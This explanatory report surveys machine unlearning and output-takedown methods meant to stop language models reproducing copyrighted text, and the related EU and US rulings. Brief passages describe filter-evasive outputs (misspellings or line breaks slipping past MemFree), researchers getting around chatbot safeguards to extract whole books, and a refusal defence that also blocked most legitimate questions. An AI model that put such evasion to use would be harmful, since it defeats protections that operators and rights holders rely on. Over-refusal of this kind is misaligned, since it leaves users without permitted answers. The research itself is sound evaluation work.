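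Methods are harder to compare across papers than these figures suggest. Batorski and colleagues combine forgetting, privacy and utility into one score. On the news data, plain gradient ascent scores 46.6 despite leaving the model with no utility, while NPO scores 40.7. The same method can also give different results in different papers. NPO with the drift penalty left verbatim recall on the books at 17.0 in MUSE but at 54.4 in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026). Dorna, Mekala and colleagues built *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for running methods and metrics, partly because inconsistent evaluation had made such comparisons unreliable. Researchers have also often recovered content that a model appeared to have forgotten.

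MUSE gives every method the exact text to forget, but a real request might not include it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note that a songwriter can name a song but not the documents from which a model learned it. They found text matching the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. On the web, the same lyrics appear in a file of computer code and a sandwich review.

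Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It counts a 100-character stretch of text as extractable if a model given the preceding 100 characters has at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it exactly. The researchers tried to remove 50 works from each of six models using SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. When search tools chose the forget set, the amount of extractable text fell by about a fifth on average for the requested works and by about a quarter for works that nobody had asked to remove.

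They then supplied the passages used in the evaluation. Extractable text fell by 99.4% for the requested works, but also by 86.3% for the other works. Losing the ability to recite other people's lyrics might not matter to a developer, but most of the books came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain works. More seriously, the models seem to have lost much of their ability to recite anything, not just 50 particular works. One model's score on a set of reasoning problems fell by 37.6 points.

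The reduction also depended on the algorithm. Jha and colleagues tested an alternative called UNDIAL on three of the models, using the same search results that had produced a 10.5% reduction under SimNPO. UNDIAL produced a 98.2% reduction. It also removed 83.5% of the extractable text from the other works.

### Erasure in law

The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains any. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people could make demands about the training files and the outputs but not about the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood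 of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, which regulators have to decide case by case. The Board suggests testing for attacks including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, which are close to two of MUSE's criteria.

Where a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, the Board's opinion leaves room for regulators to order the deletion of a dataset or even the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission has already used that remedy on smaller systems. In 2021, for example, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. Copyright owners have sought similar orders, and The New York Times asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. In the 2025 settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated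 book files but not its models.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that "unlearning" covers two different aims, removing the influence of particular data from a model and stopping the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second, because a model can piece together the same content from other training data or take it from a user's prompt. For example, MUSE's retrained model, which is the standard for perfect removal, still gets partial credit on questions about articles it never saw.

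Suppressing a model's outputs doesn't remove anything from it either. In *Nullify*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust its internal signals while it processes each question, steering it towards answering "I don't know" when asked about the forget set. They report strong forgetting with almost no loss of utility on their benchmarks. But anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the adjustment. If the law requires the data to be removed, this kind of method doesn't comply, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

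The case for unlearning is stronger if nobody treats it as proof of erasure. Retraining a large model for every request is impractical, and deleting a model because of one person's data would often be disproportionate to the harm. GROM's results on the books suggest that a developer can sometimes stop a model from reciting a known text with little downside. Changing the parameters is also more useful than an output filter when a developer publishes a downloadable model, since users can leave the filter out. The developer could unlearn the text now and delete it from the training files, so that the next model never trains on those copies.

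## CoTaEval: testing ways to stop a model reproducing protected text

In CoTaEval, Wei and colleagues apply a takedown measure meant to stop a model reproducing works on a blocklist. They then check whether the output still resembles those works, whether the model can still supply the facts in them, and how much the measure slows the model down. For example, a model trained on an article about the death of Steve Jobs should still be able to name Apple's founder, though under MUSE that answer would count as a failure to forget.

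A developer might need a takedown measure even after paying for its data. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses posts from Reddit, where users may have pasted text they had no right to share.

### Two routes to copying

Wei and colleagues tested copying from memory and from retrieved documents. For memorisation, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with three passes over CNN articles, then gave it the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the real one. For retrieval, they used the model without fine-tuning and put the whole article in the prompt along with the opening. They also ran the retrieval test on book chapters.

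CoTaEval tests a model's knowledge of news articles by asking factual questions about them and scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct answer.

### How the takedown methods work

The simplest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator gives the model before the user's question. Wei and colleagues tried six and reported the most effective, an instruction from Microsoft's Bing Chat not to violate copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. Another general method adds random noise to the model's scores for its 50 most likely next tokens. The noise makes it harder for the model to follow a memorised text, but also to write accurately.

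MemFree checks the text against the blocklist as the model writes. If the next token would complete a sequence of a set length from a listed work, the software rejects it and takes the model's next choice. For example, if the set length is six words and a listed article contains "death at the age of 56", a model that has written "death at the age of" can't continue with "56", so it may give the wrong age. Wei and colleagues also found that the models' output tended to get past the filter because of a misspelling, an extra space or a line break, which left the copied text more or less intact.

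R-CAD, or reversed context-aware decoding, subtracts the influence of the listed text. The software searches the blocklist for a passage c that is close to the user's prompt x. If it finds one, the model scores each possible next token twice, once from the prompt and once from the passage, and the software combines the scores:

new score = (1 + α) × score given x − α × score given c

Both scores also depend on the text written so far. Softmax, a standard function, turns the new scores into probabilities. Wei and colleagues set α to 3. If "Wednesday" scores 5 given the prompt and 8 given the passage, its new score is 4 × 5 − 3 × 8 = −4. If "yesterday" scores 4 and 3, its new score is 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7, so the model will almost certainly write "yesterday".

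Wei and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods. Three are versions of gradient ascent. The fourth, preference optimisation, trains the model to reply "I don't know" when asked about the listed articles. Unlearning and R-CAD apply only to memorised text.

### Eight measures and a win rate

Two of CoTaEval's eight similarity measures give the length of the longest matching run, one in characters and the other in words. Five detect near-copies: two ROUGE scores, the total length of all matching runs of more than three words, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the share of short sequences the texts have in common. The last converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists, which should catch close paraphrases.

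Wei and colleagues combine the measures into a win rate, which is the chance that a method produces text less similar to the original than a rival's when the article, measure and rival are chosen at random. A win rate of 60% doesn't mean that the method blocked 60% of the copying or that 40% of the outputs infringe copyright. A model that wrote gibberish would score well. The win rate also depends on the rivals, so adding a very weak method to the comparison would raise all the others' scores.

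### What the methods achieved

These are the results for memorised news articles:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Factual score | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 19.6 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 64.1 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
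| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 61.4 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

Preference optimisation had the highest win rate, but it cut the model's factual score by about 30% and its rating on a conversation test from 4.7 to 2.4. Finding workable settings for each unlearning method also took about 30 hours on a high-end chip, which would be a burden for a developer with frequent requests.

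R-CAD seems to preserve every fact only because its search normally finds no listed passage close enough to a factual question. When Wei and colleagues made it retrieve the relevant article, its factual score fell to 5.7.

The system prompt appears to offer the best trade-off in the table on average, but the model still produced long copied passages in some cases, and one of those could be enough for a lawsuit. Its success also varied by model. In the retrieval test on news, it had the highest win rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, at 59.1%, but only 28.4% on the 70-billion-parameter version, where MemFree reached 62.8%.

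Llama 2 dates from 2023, and fine-tuning is a crude substitute for the memorisation that happens in pretraining. Fine-tuning also seems to have damaged the model, whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 48.2 to 35.3 before any takedown. Wei and colleagues set no threshold above which an output would infringe, which is reasonable because courts judge similarity case by case.

Several of the same researchers, including Huang, Shi and Henderson, worked with Luxi He on *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), a related study of images. Wei and colleagues cite it as evidence that image and video models can reproduce copyrighted characters. A character is harder to put on a blocklist than a passage of text because no fixed sequence of words or pixels defines it.

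### Newer takedown methods

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, focused on the long quotations that don't show up in averages. Their method, BloomScrub, searches a finished answer for quotations from the blocklist and has a model rewrite them, several times if necessary. If a long quotation survives, the system can refuse to answer. On one set of news articles, BloomScrub cut the longest copied run from 126 words to 11 and barely changed the factual score, from 47.9 to 47.8. With a system prompt instead, the longest run stayed at 126 words. BloomScrub's guarantee covers only verbatim quotation, not close paraphrase.

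A blocklist protects only the works on it. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by running an ordinary model alongside a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method mixes the two models' probabilities, following the ordinary model as closely as it can within a fixed budget for departing from the safe one. The models tend to disagree sharply when the ordinary model starts to recite a memorised novel, so the budget limits how much of the novel it can reproduce.

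The prompt can also use up some of the budget in advance. Borrowing from detectors such as Min-K% Prob, He and colleagues look at the few prompt tokens to which the ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than the safe model does. Across several pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary and safe models. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it took only about 1.1 times as long to run.

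Close paraphrase is still a problem. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) made two models memorise five public-domain novels and compared three defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to prefer refusals to copying cut verbatim copying by 99%, but 58% of its answers to factual questions degenerated into repetition. The same training caused much less repetition on the other model, Mistral 7B. Another defence refuses to answer when the model's internal signals suggest it is about to copy. On Llama, this defence cut verbatim copying by 89%, but it also refused 84% of questions about events in the novels and 16% of simple factual questions.

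Human raters found far more paraphrase than the automatic test did. They judged that 48% of a sample of the undefended Llama model's answers about events in the novels might reproduce protected content, while the test flagged 5% of answers to such questions. CoTaEval's measure of meaning uses the same software, so there is reason to distrust it too, although Wei and colleagues use it only to rank methods and set no cutoff.

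### How much of a book models can reproduce

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which could reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel in short passages. The researchers also got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

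The same model could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size. Llama had retained less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. From books published after Llama's training ended, the researchers found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so the other results are unlikely to be due to chance.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying, with mixed results. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report tests of four chatbots in 2025. Their most successful runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok. Across eleven books still in copyright, most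 experiments recovered 10% of the text or less.

Another much-discussed but less reliable figure comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37 to infer memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also lacks the control tests that would show how many matches have causes other than memorisation. Cooper accepts that its longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but published the criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in court.

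### Output filters and fair use

The legal case for filters comes from *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), by Peter Henderson (later a co-author of CoTaEval) and colleagues. Fair use favours transformative uses, which give the original a new purpose or character. A model that recites long passages does not transform them, so its developer has a weaker defence. Henderson and colleagues therefore encouraged research into technical measures that make outputs differ from the training texts in content as well as wording.

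The first US rulings on training language models with books are consistent with this argument. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), the judge held that training on books was fair use and noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text. The plaintiffs did not claim that any such text had reached users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, the judge also ruled for Meta, on evidence that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books.

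Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of plaintiffs had strong evidence of copied outputs. The rulings therefore do not settle what would happen to a developer whose model reproduced a plaintiff's book. The *Kadrey* judge also stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view of filters in its May 2025 report on AI training. It reasoned that the amount a developer copies may count less against the developer if effective limits keep protected text out of the model's outputs. The Office also said that some uses in training may be fair and others not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

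Preventing a model from reproducing protected text may not be enough to avoid copyright liability. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on another company's editorial work. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court rejected fair use where a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. The tool gave lawyers passages from court opinions (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026), which copyright does not protect, so a filter on its output would probably not have helped Ross.

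### Is the model itself a copy?

A filter also can't remove a copy that a court finds in the model's parameters. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed on whether a model can be a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which it also reproduced in its outputs. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

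Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet decided the question. The Copyright Office's position is closer to the Munich court's. It reasons that parameters are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case for this. They expect US courts to find a copy only where someone can extract the work without much difficulty. The article discloses that Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

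If they are right, a strong filter might help a chatbot operator, since users can't easily get around it. It would help the developer of a downloadable model much less.

The measurements of book copying give rights holders a strong argument about particular works. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of a Harry Potter novel, every download may distribute another copy. Cooper and colleagues note that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work and that a court could order infringing models destroyed.

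Developers can cite the same experiments, in which most models retained little of most books. Plaintiffs therefore have to show copying book by book, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions. They also suggest that someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to extract a passage should bear some responsibility for the copying. That argument is weaker when a model produces long passages on request, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did.

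As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). An important ruling may come from New York, where the defendants in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI have asked a federal judge to decide in their favour without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, argues that training is fair use and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the dispute. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief to the court that training is not transformative, that developers can already buy licences, and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't support OpenAI's position. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits that month.
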